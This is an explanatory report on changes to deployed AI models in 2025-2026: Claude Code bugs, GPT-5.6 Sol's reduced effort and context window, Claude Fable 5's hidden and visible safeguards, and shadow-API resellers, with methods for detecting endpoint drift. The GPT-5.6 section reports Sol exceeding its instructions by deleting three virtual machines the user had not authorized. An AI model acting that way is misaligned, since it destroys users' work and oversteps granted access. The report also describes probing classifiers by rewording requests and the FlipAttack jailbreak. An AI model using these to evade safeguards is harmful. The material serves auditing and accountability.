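In its incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic thanked users on September 9 for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the two bugs it had found by then.

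### Three changes to Claude Code

The faults of spring 2026 were in the software around the model. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, they affected Claude Code, the Claude Agent SDK (a toolkit for building agents) and Claude Cowork. They did not affect customers who sent their own requests to the API, the interface through which programs call the model.

| Change | In force | Models | Effect |
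|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster replies that users found less intelligent |
| Earlier reasoning deleted after an idle hour, and then, through a bug, on every turn | March 26 to April 10 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tools |
| System prompt with strict word limits | April 16 to April 20 | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | 3 percent drop on one evaluation |

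Anthropic lowered the default effort setting on purpose. At high effort, Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In internal tests, medium effort was much faster and only slightly less intelligent. A message in the product explained the change, and users could switch back, but most kept the new default.

To save costs, Claude Code was supposed to delete old reasoning once, after a conversation had been idle for an hour. By then the server had discarded its cache of the conversation and had to process everything again, so the deletion would shorten the first new request. A coding error instead made Claude Code delete all but the latest block of reasoning on every later turn, and Claude continued to edit files without a record of why it had started. The repeated deletions also stopped the server from reusing its cache, and Anthropic believes this is why some customers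 used up their allowances faster. The error passed human and automated code review and several kinds of test, and engineers took more than a week to find it.

Anthropic set the word limits, at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final answer, because Opus 4.7 tends to write at length. Weeks of testing showed no loss, and the 3 percent drop appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, removing one line of the prompt at a time. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic missed all three problems because of differences between what staff and customers were using. That can't fully explain the effort setting, because Anthropic had measured a small loss there and accepted it.

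Whether these changes made a different model depends on what counts as the prompt x in Gao and colleagues' equation, P(y | x) = Q(y | x). The probabilities of the replies stayed the same in March and April if x is everything that reaches the weights, including the system prompt, the effort setting and the earlier reasoning, but they changed if x is only what the user typed. API customers write the whole request, so they had the same model throughout. Claude Code subscribers control only part of it, so they got a different model by every standard except identical weights. Developers who built products on the Agent SDK may have thought of themselves as API customers, but they received changes meant for Anthropic's own product.

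### A bug or a cut?

Some users concluded in 2025 that Anthropic was giving them worse models to save money. *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, by Suiche, reproduces an August 29 post accusing the company of serving "1.58-bit quantized models during daytime". (A weight limited to the three values −1, 0 and 1 holds log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits.) Anthropic answered in the postmortem: "We never reduce model quality due to demand, time of day, or server load."

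Neither the post nor the postmortem offers evidence of such quantization, and Anthropic's account is specific enough to be credible. It gives dates, models and mechanisms, and admits errors that made the company look careless, but only Anthropic has the logs. Kellogg appreciated the detail but called it the minimum level of transparency and said customers deserved more.

Customers could not distinguish a router that sent 16 percent of requests to the wrong servers from a company that switched to a cheaper model at busy times, because both produce bad replies on some days and for some people. A change in how Anthropic distributed its load even made the routing fault worse. Anthropic's promise was about its intentions, so it could be honest even if customers were justified in complaining about the replies.

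Anthropic's April statement that it never intentionally degrades its models is harder to defend as worded, because in March it had knowingly traded some intelligence for speed. The statement is true if "models" means the weights and the API. But subscribers who found Claude Code worse in March were also right, and the cause was that decision, which Anthropic now calls the wrong trade-off. On April 23 it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

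### Watching an endpoint from outside

Customers do not have to rely on impressions to know when an endpoint has changed. The changes can be large. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study by Kirgis and colleagues in which ChatGPT-5's balance of harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations reversed within two months under the same model name. Such changes also matter to regulators because, as *Silent Updates* (2026) points out, the system in service may no longer be the one described in compliance documents.

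The cheapest method uses log-probabilities, the logarithms of the token probabilities, which some endpoints return on request. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x" and ask for one token. Batching makes the values fluctuate, so they repeat the request and average. If ā_i and b̄_i are the average log-probabilities of token i before and after a suspected change, and n is the number of tokens seen, the test computes

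S = (1/n) Σ_i |ā_i − b̄_i|

It then mixes the two sets of replies, splits them at random many times, and counts how often a random split gives an S at least as large. If that rarely happens, the endpoint has probably changed.

Hourly checks cost $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for the test that Gao and colleagues used on the Llama endpoints. The method could detect a single step of fine-tuning, which is one small adjustment of the weights after training on one conversation. The researchers monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers, none of them Anthropic, for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. No provider confirmed a change; Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, and xAI and Fireworks did not answer.

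Only 23 percent of the endpoints that Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) could reach through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models, returned log-probabilities. Their method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* needs only the output text. It looks for border inputs, which are short prompts for which two tokens tie for first place. If d is the gap between the two logits and T is the temperature, the leading token has probability 1 / (1 + exp(−d/T)). Suppose an update moves d from 0 to 0.05. At temperature 1, the probability rises from 0.5 to 0.51, which is very hard to notice. At temperature 0.01, it rises from 0.5 to 0.993, so the second token almost never appears.

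The test finds border inputs by sending random short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that give more than one answer. Coarse rounding and noise from batching make ties common, so a fully deterministic server would probably yield few such inputs. With five border inputs and three samples of each, hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. After one step of fine-tuning, the test scored the changed model higher than the unchanged one 87 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. On 53 live endpoints, it found eight lasting changes in 23 days. One occurred when Together.ai redirected requests for a 7-billion-weight Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion weights, according to the company's public changelog.

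*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that uses 800 short requests per check and compares the replies' meanings as well as their wording. It detected 8-bit quantization and a switch of serving software at the next check, but needed 18 checks to detect a temperature change from 0.7 to 0.6. In December 2025 it flagged the host Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

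These tools would have had mixed success with Claude. When a share of requests goes to faulty servers, the distribution of replies can shift by at most that share. The border-input monitor flagged a live endpoint only when the shift exceeded 0.5 for at least four days, so it would have missed a fault that affected 16 percent of requests. A log-probability test could miss the top-k bug, because the logits were correct and the error came afterward. In March 2026, any monitor of the API would have correctly reported no change while Claude Code subscribers were complaining.

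*Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* describes a tracker that the company MarginLab built in response to the 2025 postmortem. It runs programming tasks through Claude Code itself. In early 2026, qwesr123, in *Claude Code daily benchmarks for degradation tracking*, pointed to a statistically significant drop of about 4 percent over a month. Such tests are slow to detect small changes. The word limits of April 2026 lowered performance on one evaluation by 3 percent and lasted four days, so a tracker running 50 tasks a day would have had only 200 results before Anthropic removed them. If Claude solved half of those tasks, the standard error of its score would have been 3.5 points, about as large as the drop.

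## GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026: a smaller thinking budget and a shorter context window

In July 2026, users of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol complained, as Claude's users had, that the model's work had become shallower. The dispute was about how much the model reasons before it answers and how much text it can take into account. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, denied that the company had downgraded the model but acknowledged changes to both settings. He called the change in reasoning effort a temporary experiment and said OpenAI had reversed it.

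### The episode by date

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, with at most 922,000 for input and 128,000 for output. Codex subscribers initially got much less. *The 272K Reality* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's servers set the window in Codex to 372,000 tokens at launch and cut it to 272,000 on July 13. Codex keeps 5 percent in reserve, so the usable window shrank by 27 percent, from 353,400 tokens to 258,400.

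| Date (2026) | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI previews Sol, with 372,000 tokens in Codex | Settings sent by OpenAI's servers |
| July 9 | General release | OpenAI's announcement |
| July 13 | Window falls to 272,000 tokens | Server settings; Sottiaux confirms the cut and calls it temporary |
| July 12 to 19 | Average wait for a reply rises from 18 to 59 seconds | One user's log |
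| July 18 | Codex 0.144.6 "corrects" the window to 272,000 tokens | OpenAI's release notes |
| July | Work seems shallower, and one user reads an effort value of 128 | Users' reports |
| July | Effort experiment ends | Sottiaux's statement |
| August 18 | News reports that subscribers can switch on the full window | Sottiaux's announcement |

Sottiaux said on July 13 that OpenAI had shortened the window because the larger one used up more of subscribers' allowances than intended, and that the company would work to restore the larger one "in the days to come". The explanation is plausible, because OpenAI's API prices jump at exactly 272,000 input tokens. Input costs $5 per million tokens up to that length, but beyond it the whole request is charged at a higher rate, with input at $10 per million and output at 50% more than usual. A prompt of 272,000 tokens costs $1.36, and one of 273,000 costs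 $2.73.

Sol also used more tokens than its predecessor. The developer Vincent Schmalbach compared two 14-day periods of his own work at the "xhigh" effort level and found that GPT-5.5 used 7.30 million tokens per session, while Sol used 16.45 million. The Chinese technology site 雷峰网 reported that OpenAI reset every Codex user's allowance on July 16.

The July 18 release notes annoyed users because they described the cut as fixing an error. A note by an OpenAI engineer, sayan-oai, in *Backport refreshed bundled model metadata to 0.144* supports a more innocent explanation, that the installed program still had older settings than the servers and the update made them match. The same update revised the standing instructions that Codex gives GPT-5.6, which could also have changed how the model worked.

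Users could not easily undo the cut because, according to a bug report Vaughan cites, setting the window's size manually in Codex stopped the program from shortening long conversations properly. In early August users were still asking for the 372,000-token window. 杨 (2026) then reported in *Codex 中 GPT-5.6 Sol 百万上下文放开*, for the Chinese news site DoNews, that OpenAI had let subscribers choose a window of almost 1.05 million tokens. Some who chose it found that their allowance ran out much faster.

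### What a "juice" value of 128 proves

"Juice" is an internal number that reportedly sets how much reasoning an OpenAI model does. Before Sol's launch, the website Beeble relayed leaks that OpenAI had raised juice from 768 to 960. One tester's spaceship design took 87 minutes on what was thought to be the new model, compared with 34 minutes on GPT-5.5. In July, a user got Sol to output a juice value of 128.

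A model's output about its own settings is weak evidence of what they are. If Sol's effort level is set in the prompt, as it is for gpt-oss, Sol could have copied a real value. But language models also generate plausible, made-up answers to such questions. Even a real 128 might belong to a lower effort level or another product, and nobody outside OpenAI knows the units, so we can't conclude that Sol was doing 7.5 times less thinking. A better test would be to run the same problems at the same effort level before and after the change, and compare the number of reasoning tokens and the share of correct answers.

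Sottiaux's statement is much stronger evidence that OpenAI changed the effort setting, because he had no reason to invent an experiment that partly supported the complaints. The claim that OpenAI made the change to save money remains an inference.

The logged waiting times are not evidence of reduced effort either, because a model that thinks less normally answers sooner, and these replies were slower. The slowest tenth took more than 154 seconds on July 19, up from 33 seconds a week earlier. Vaughan suggests that new customers, reset allowances and extra summarizing overloaded the servers, and treats the delays and the shorter window as results of the same shortage. That may be right, but Sottiaux attributed the shorter window to how Codex charged for usage.

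### How effort changes an answer

Let x be the prompt, e the effort setting, r the model's working, which is usually hidden from the customer, and y the reply. The probability of a reply is then

P(y | x, e) = Σ_r P(r | x, e) · P(y | x, e, r)

where the sum runs over every possible piece of working. A lower e makes short working more likely, so it changes the distribution of replies although every weight stays the same. The researcher Sebastian Raschka puts the difference this way: choosing between Sol and its smaller siblings Terra and Luna roughly means choosing how much computation went into training, while the effort setting determines how much goes into answering.

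Extra working helps because the model can try an approach, notice that it fails and try another. Suppose each attempt at a problem succeeds 30 percent of the time and the model always recognizes a success. With n attempts, its chance of solving the problem is

1 − 0.7^n

which is 30 percent for one attempt, 76 percent for four, 94 percent for eight and 99.7 percent for sixteen. Halving the budget from sixteen attempts to eight costs about 5 points, while halving it from eight to four costs 18. On an easy problem, where each attempt succeeds 90 percent of the time, two attempts already give 99 percent. A cut in effort can therefore be invisible to most customers and obvious to those with the hardest work.

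A single score also describes real models poorly, so OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) plots scores as curves across levels of effort. On 350 questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, it gives Sol's top score as 55.5 percent, well above the 31 percent that OpenAI treats as strong expert performance. A customer at a lower effort level is using the same weights, but at a different point on the curve. Vals AI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), an independent benchmark page, likewise lists "max" effort as part of the configuration it tested. If OpenAI reduces the thinking budget for "max", those scores no longer describe what customers get.

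A change in effort can affect a model's safety as well as its accuracy, and may improve one while worsening the other. OpenAI found that Sol was more likely than GPT-5.5 to exceed its instructions in coding work, and suspects that its persistence at the highest effort levels is part of the cause. In one case, a user authorized Sol to delete three virtual machines. Sol could not find them, so it cleaned up three others without asking and may have destroyed unsaved work. However, monitoring programs can generally detect misbehaviour more easily when a model works for longer.

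According to the system card, OpenAI also keeps revising models after launch. The card's figures for older models come from recent snapshots and may differ slightly from those published at launch. A user who compares today's results with a launch-day score may therefore be comparing different snapshots as well as different effort settings.

### When a conversation no longer fits

Suppose a programmer begins a Codex session by telling the model never to touch the billing database, and the conversation grows to 300,000 tokens. The model could still read that instruction in its original words in the 372,000-token window, but the software has to remove part of the conversation to fit the smaller one.

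It can drop the oldest messages, but the instruction would be among the first removed. It can drop the middle, which keeps the instruction and the latest messages but may lose the record of what the model has already tried. Codex uses compaction, in which the model summarizes the conversation and continues from the summary, so the instruction is kept only if the summary includes it. Programmers can protect important rules by putting them in AGENTS.md, a file that Codex loads at the start of a session and keeps through compaction.

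A shorter window makes these losses more frequent. If each summary takes up 20,000 tokens and Codex compacts only when the usable window is full, a task that produces a million tokens needs two compactions with the old window and four with the new one. Each compaction can drop details that later summaries can't recover.

Software can also delete the model's earlier reasoning and keep everything else, as the Claude Code bug did in spring 2026. Any program between the customer and the model, including a code editor, an agent framework or a test program, can make these cuts without an error message, even when the provider offers a much larger window. A customer can check by comparing the number of input tokens the provider reports with the length of the conversation, or by placing an unusual fact near the start and asking about it later.

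### Two settings triple a score

OpenAI found such cuts in a test of its own model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The test was ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player must work out the rules. It scores models on how efficiently they use their moves compared with people. Sol scored only 7.8 percent, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 percent. Sol's result puzzled OpenAI engineers because the model had solved long-standing problems in mathematics, so they examined the harness, the program that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back to the game.

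OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes two problems with the harness. The harness deleted Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a record of moves and brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also discarded the oldest messages, so Sol lost the observations behind its earlier conclusions too.

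The engineers rebuilt the harness to keep the reasoning and use compaction instead of dropping old messages. The weights did not change. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48 percent.

| Harness, GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games | Score | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Official: deletes reasoning, drops oldest messages | 13.3% | about six times as many |
| OpenAI's: keeps reasoning, uses compaction | 38.3% | baseline |

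The better result took far less thinking, because Sol no longer had to interpret the game from scratch before each move. Someone who counted only output tokens would have concluded that OpenAI's harness gave the model a smaller budget and made it worse. So for the July complaints, a fall in reasoning tokens would be a reason to check the quality of the answers, but not proof of a decline.

OpenAI reports only the combined effect, so the contribution of each setting is unclear. It also had an interest in a higher score. The benchmark's organizers chose a plain harness so that every model would face the same conditions, whereas OpenAI's version matches how it trains and sells Sol. Both setups are reasonable, but a score from one should not be compared with a rival's score from the other. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the next flagship scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, so Sol's low scores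 soon stopped being a guide to the limits of language models.

### What a customer buys with "max"

OpenAI had good reasons to adjust a busy service. Codex subscribers pay a fixed fee and share the same servers, so a model that uses twice as many tokens either costs OpenAI more or uses up subscribers' allowances sooner. Many tasks gain little from the last doubling of effort, and a provider has to try lower settings to find out which. Vaughan (2026), in *The Context Window Gap*, calls the 272,000-token limit sensible engineering but accepts that users were right to be frustrated.

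Users have a stronger case on effort than on the context window. OpenAI's API lets a customer choose from six effort levels, from "none" to "max". The levels don't specify a number of tokens, and Schmalbach's logs suggest that "xhigh" already meant far more work on Sol than on GPT-5.5. But someone who selects the highest level wants as much work as the service offers and accepts a longer wait. If a provider lowers the budget behind that level, the customer has no higher setting to switch to. When Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort in March 2026, by contrast, it told users, and they could change it back.

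An unannounced experiment also makes complaints hard to judge. If OpenAI ran it on only some accounts, two people who both chose "max" on the same day would have received replies from different distributions. Anthropic promised in 2025 not to reduce quality because of load. An OpenAI employee has said in an online discussion that the company doesn't switch to heavily quantized models, but a provider could keep a promise about quantization and still give customers less reasoning.

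Users made similar complaints about GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Willison (2026), in *GPT‑6 Astra*, dates the start of the rollout to September 3, so any record of its earlier behaviour was short. Users cannot tell from daily work whether a model has become weaker or their tasks have become harder. A falling rating on a leaderboard of head-to-head contests is also poor evidence of a weaker model, because an unchanged model loses more often as stronger ones join. Repeated runs of a fixed set of tasks, like MarginLab's for Claude Code, would be stronger evidence.

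## Claude Fable 5 in June 2026: hidden steering and rerouted requests

The complaints about GPT-5.6 Sol concerned settings that apply to every request. A provider can also change a model's answers only on certain subjects, so most customers never encounter the change. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5, released on June 9, 2026. The company passed requests on some subjects to an older model and told the user. It also weakened Fable 5's answers on one subject without telling the user, a policy it dropped within two days.

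### One set of weights, two names

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5 lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5, but Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted partners who defend important software, because the model is good enough at exploiting software flaws to be dangerous. The two cost the same per token.

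The safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for risky requests. Anthropic's launch announcement listed three areas the classifiers cover: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (extracting a model's abilities to train a competing one). When a classifier flagged a request in Anthropic's apps, the user saw a notice and the answer came from Claude Opus 4.8, the company's next most capable model. The API by default returned a refusal with a reason, but developers could opt in to a fallback.

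Anthropic reported fallbacks in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but that average hides large differences between users. Most requests about biology and chemistry triggered a fallback, so a biologist who chose Fable 5 for work mostly got Opus 4.8. If f(x) is the probability that a classifier flags prompt x, the app's replies follow the distribution

P(y | x) = (1 − f(x)) · P_Fable(y | x) + f(x) · P_Opus(y | x)

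For most prompts, f(x) is close to zero and Fable 5 behaves like Mythos 5. In June 2026, f(x) was close to one for a question about viruses.

Benchmark scores show the same pattern, because Anthropic tested Fable 5 with its safeguards on.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro, harder repairs | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
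| OSWorld-Verified, using a computer | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line tasks | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

On Terminal-Bench, a classifier interrupted 20.9 percent of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 took over. If those attempts had been typical, and Opus had done as well on them as it did overall, Fable 5 would have scored 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9 percent. Its actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus may do worse when it takes over partway through. With 445 attempts per model, the gap could also be due to chance.

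For some tests, Anthropic's summary gives a score for Mythos 5 but none for Fable 5. On HealthBench Professional, a test of medical work, Mythos 5 scored 66.0 and Opus 4.8 scored 56.9, and a doctor choosing Fable 5 could not tell which score was the better guide to its performance.

### Three ways to weaken an answer

The system card also described a safeguard that the launch announcement left out. It applied to requests involving "frontier LLM development", which includes building software to train large language models and designing chips for machine learning. Anthropic has since replaced the passage, but Willison (2026) quotes the original in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. Fable 5 would still answer these requests itself, but less effectively and without notifying the user. Anthropic would do this through methods such as prompt modification, steering vectors or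 parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The passage does not specify which method applied to which request, or how much worse the answers became.

Prompt modification means that the provider's software edits the text before it reaches the weights, for example by adding an instruction to give only general advice. Anthropic's word limits in Claude Code worked the same way, except that they applied to every request.

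A steering vector changes the activations that the model computes for each token. An engineer can find one by running two sets of texts through the model, one with some trait and one without, and subtracting the average activations. Suppose a model had only two activations per token, where real models have thousands. If they average (0.8, 0.3) on precise technical advice and (0.3, 0.8) on vague advice, the difference is v = (−0.5, 0.5), which points from precise to vague. For flagged requests, the server then replaces the activations h with

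h′ = h + α · v

where α sets the strength. Suppose that the next token can be either the start of a precise answer or the start of a vague one, and that the precise token's logit exceeds the vague one's by 2h₁ − h₂. With h = (1.0, 0.4), the lead is 1.6, so the precise token has a probability of 0.83. With α = 1, h′ is (0.5, 0.9), the lead shrinks to 0.1, and the probability falls to 0.52.

A provider that steers a model can truthfully say it has not altered the stored weights. But adding a fixed steering vector to the model's activations has the same effect as changing a bias, which is a weight that some models add to their activations as a constant. The customer therefore gets the same replies that a model with slightly different weights would give.

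Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small number of extra weights and leaves the original ones alone. In the most common form, LoRA, the server replaces a weight matrix W with

W′ = W + B · A

where B and A are two thin matrices. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. With B eight columns wide and A eight rows high, the two together hold 65,536, or 0.4 percent as many. An adapter this small is cheap to store, and a server can apply it to one request and leave it out of the next.

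Of the three methods, only fine-tuning adds newly trained weights, so it most clearly breaks the standard of same files. The other two keep the weights but change the configuration around them. On flagged requests, all three break the standard of same distribution, and they are designed to break the standard of same task performance. Anthropic reports that early prototypes of the safeguard also had the side effect of causing repeated reasoning failures, with signs of apparent distress in the model. The launched version did not increase those signs.

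### Why an ordinary audit would miss it

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03 percent of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1 percent of organizations. Those organizations were probably affected often. If each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have altered roughly 30 percent of their requests. The share would be lower if they were unusually heavy users, as companies that build AI models are likely to be.

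Suppose an auditor draws n requests at random from all of Fable 5's traffic. The chance that at least one of them is affected is

1 − (1 − 0.0003)^n

For 1,000 requests, this chance is 26 percent. The auditor would need about 10,000 requests for a 95 percent chance of including at least one such request. Real audits are less likely to include one, because their prompts are not a random sample of traffic. Gao and colleagues tested Llama endpoints mostly with fragments of Wikipedia articles, which would not trigger a safeguard on chip design however many were sent.

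An auditor whose sample includes affected requests must also detect that the answers are worse. Suppose the safeguard lowered the success rate on flagged tasks from 70 to 60 percent. The average success rate across all traffic would then fall by 0.003 percentage points. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the 5 percent significance level, the auditor would need about 3.7 billion requests with the safeguard and as many without it. If every request were on a flagged subject, about 350 of each would be enough.

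An auditor who knows the subject can therefore run a practical test, but needs answers to compare against. Mythos 5 is the obvious source, though few outsiders could use it. The auditor could instead describe the same engineering problem twice, once as part of training a language model and once as part of a weather simulation, and compare the solutions. A consistent gap would suggest that the safeguard was active, but the model might just perform better in one field. The auditor would also have to suspect that subject before testing it. Outsiders learned of this safeguard because Anthropic disclosed it on one page of a 319-page document.

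### Why Anthropic hid the safeguard

Anthropic gave separate reasons for restricting this work and for hiding the restriction. It restricted the work because it worried that Fable 5 would help other developers more quickly build equally risky models that lacked comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already forbid customers from using Claude to develop competing models, but that would not stop developers who were willing to break the terms.

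The argument for hiding the safeguard is that a visible one helps attackers find wording that gets past the classifier. They can submit a request, see whether it triggers a notice, change a few words and try again. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* describes an automated attack of this kind, which the UK AI Security Institute used against Anthropic's earlier classifiers. If the only sign of a flagged request is a slightly worse answer, an attacker may need hundreds of replies, rather than one, to tell whether the request was flagged.

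In its statement after the backlash, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Anthropic added that hidden safeguards can be targeted more narrowly. A visible classifier must also catch requests that merely resemble forbidden ones, or attackers will find a way around it. Making such a classifier robust takes time, and Anthropic wanted to release the model quickly.

This reasoning is sound but incomplete. If hiding works better, why did Anthropic not also hide its cybersecurity safeguards, where misuse seems more dangerous? The LessWrong essay on the silent safeguards raises this question in a footnote. Anthropic's statement suggests that the company chose the hidden version because it was faster to finish, not because this subject needed more secrecy.

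### The objections

*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) drew attention to the passage on the day of the release. Ready, a developer who trains small models for a travel website, argues that ordinary software companies now do work that only AI laboratories did a few years ago. When Fable 5 gives such a company bad advice about a training problem, the company cannot tell whether the model made a mistake, the problem has no solution, or a hidden restriction applied. Ready misreads the 0.03 percent as a share of developers rather than of traffic, but the argument does not depend on the figure.

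Hidden errors are also harder to correct, because users can't report a mistaken flag they don't know about. According to the LessWrong essay, reports from users who saw mistaken notices made Anthropic's earlier classifiers more accurate. Several safety researchers told the essay's author that they could not work out whether their own research counted as frontier development, so they hesitated to use Fable 5 at all.

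Other critics objected to the restriction itself. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI, who pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. Dean Ball, a former White House technology adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopoly. In Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, the open-model researcher Nathan Lambert accepted the visible biology and cybersecurity filters, though he found them frustrating, and asked why Anthropic had not built a visible filter for AI research too.

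thezvi considers the hidden policy a serious mistake, while granting the best defence of it, that it would have disturbed fewer people's work than a visible one. If the safeguard affects 0.03 percent of requests but users worry about 3 percent of them, the worry does more harm than the safeguard. thezvi would therefore prefer a visible fallback even if it affected ten times as many requests, because users would know what happened and still get an answer from Opus 4.8. This seems right for customers who have to rely on the model's work. A researcher who knows that a weak answer came from Opus can try another model, but one who doesn't know that Fable 5 was steered may conclude that the idea was bad.

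### The reversal and its price

By June 10, Anthropic had told Goldman that it would make the safeguard visible, and apologized for making the wrong trade-off. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the details that followed. Flagged requests would now fall back to Opus 4.8 with a notice each time, and the API would return a reason for each refusal. Anthropic revised the system card on June 11 and listed the changes at the front.

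Anthropic warned that the visible version would flag more harmless requests while the company improved the classifiers, but did not estimate how many. A commenter on the LessWrong essay soon had a harmless request flagged. They were using Fable 5 to check the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper when Anthropic's software switched the conversation to Opus 4.8. The work was still good, and the commenter would not have noticed the switch without being told.

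The reversal only partly satisfied critics. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction on AI research entirely, and Lambert praised the quick change but thought it did not fully restore trust. The visible version is still much better for testing, because the API's response records each refusal and fallback. A customer can therefore count how often Fable 5 did not answer and on which subjects.

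### OpenAI's safety routing

OpenAI had already switched models on sensitive subjects. In September 2025, it announced that ChatGPT would pass some conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, said later that month that ChatGPT switched models for single messages and would tell users which model was active if they asked. Answering on request is weaker than giving notice, because users have to suspect a switch before they ask.

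Many of the people who complained had chosen GPT-4o for its manner and did not want replies from a different model, even one that reasons better. The substitution failed the same-distribution standard, regardless of how it affected the quality of the answers.

In February 2026, OpenAI introduced a fallback closer to Anthropic's, rerouting Codex requests that looked like risky cybersecurity work from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2. OpenAI documented the policy and expected it to affect a very small portion of traffic, but Codex did not at first notify users when their requests were rerouted. A programmer who knew the policy might therefore still not have known which model had written a particular piece of code. Like Fable 5's hidden safeguard, the rerouting would have been hard to detect with an audit on ordinary programming tasks.

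### The fallback keeps changing

Fable 5's safeguards changed again over the summer. Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June after the US government imposed export controls. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that both models returned by July 1, and that Fable 5 had a new classifier. In over 99 percent of cases, the classifier blocked the jailbreak technique that had prompted the controls.

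In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that separate permitted biology questions from restricted ones. This cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85 percent, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). By then the fallback model had also changed from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5. Both f(x) and P_Opus in the formula above had therefore changed, although Anthropic had announced no change to Fable 5's weights. A hospital that tested Fable 5 on questions about lab results would mostly have measured Opus 4.8 in June and Fable 5 in August.

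Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next version. Its system card describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as two configurations with identical weights. Biologists can apply for access to Mythos 5.1 with fewer restrictions on life sciences, and Anthropic planned a similar program for cybersecurity. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 to run Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and is open to all Claude Enterprise customers. An Enterprise customer whose security questions trigger a fallback in Fable 5.1 can therefore still use the same weights to scan its code through Claude Security.

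## Unofficial resellers: substitution by a provider that hides it

Anthropic and OpenAI publicly acknowledged their rerouting, and both have reputations to protect. Some resellers of the same models have much less to lose. A reseller can charge for an expensive model, serve a cheap one under the expensive model's name, and keep the difference. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared three resellers with the official services.

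### Shadow APIs

Zhang and colleagues call these services shadow APIs. A shadow API sells access to a developer's model through the reseller's own account, does not document where it sends requests, and works in regions where the developer refuses to sell. OpenAI, for example, does not offer direct access from China, Russia or Iran. Azure and OpenRouter do not count as shadow APIs, because their routes are public.

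Many of the customers are researchers. The team began with 2,113 papers with published code from two 2024 conferences. Of the 92 projects that called a language model over an API, 21 used a shadow API. The team then searched GitHub for the same addresses and found 17 services and 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Most of the authors worked in places such as China, where access to some closed models is restricted. Individuals who did not disclose a verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17 services, and four services had closed by the time the team wrote up its results.

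Between September and December 2025, the team tested eight models on each of three popular resellers, which it labels A, E and H. The largest gap between official and resold models was on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical licensing exams. Google's own Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8 percent correctly, while the resellers' versions averaged 37 percent. On AIME 2025, reseller A scored 40 points below the official service with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 39 points below with DeepSeek-Reasoner. Reseller E averaged only 2.6 points below the official services across AIME and GPQA.

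Safety results changed too. FlipAttack disguises a harmful request by reversing its letters. On one set of such requests, a judge model scored the harmfulness of replies from 0 to 1, giving the official Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.90 and the resellers' versions about 0.67. A researcher who tested Gemini through a reseller would have underestimated the risk. A model that reasons less may fail to decode the reversed text, so the lower score does not necessarily mean the resold model was more cautious. Under a different attack, reseller A's GPT-5 mini scored 0.04 and the official model 0.02, a difference small enough to be noise.

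### Fingerprinting

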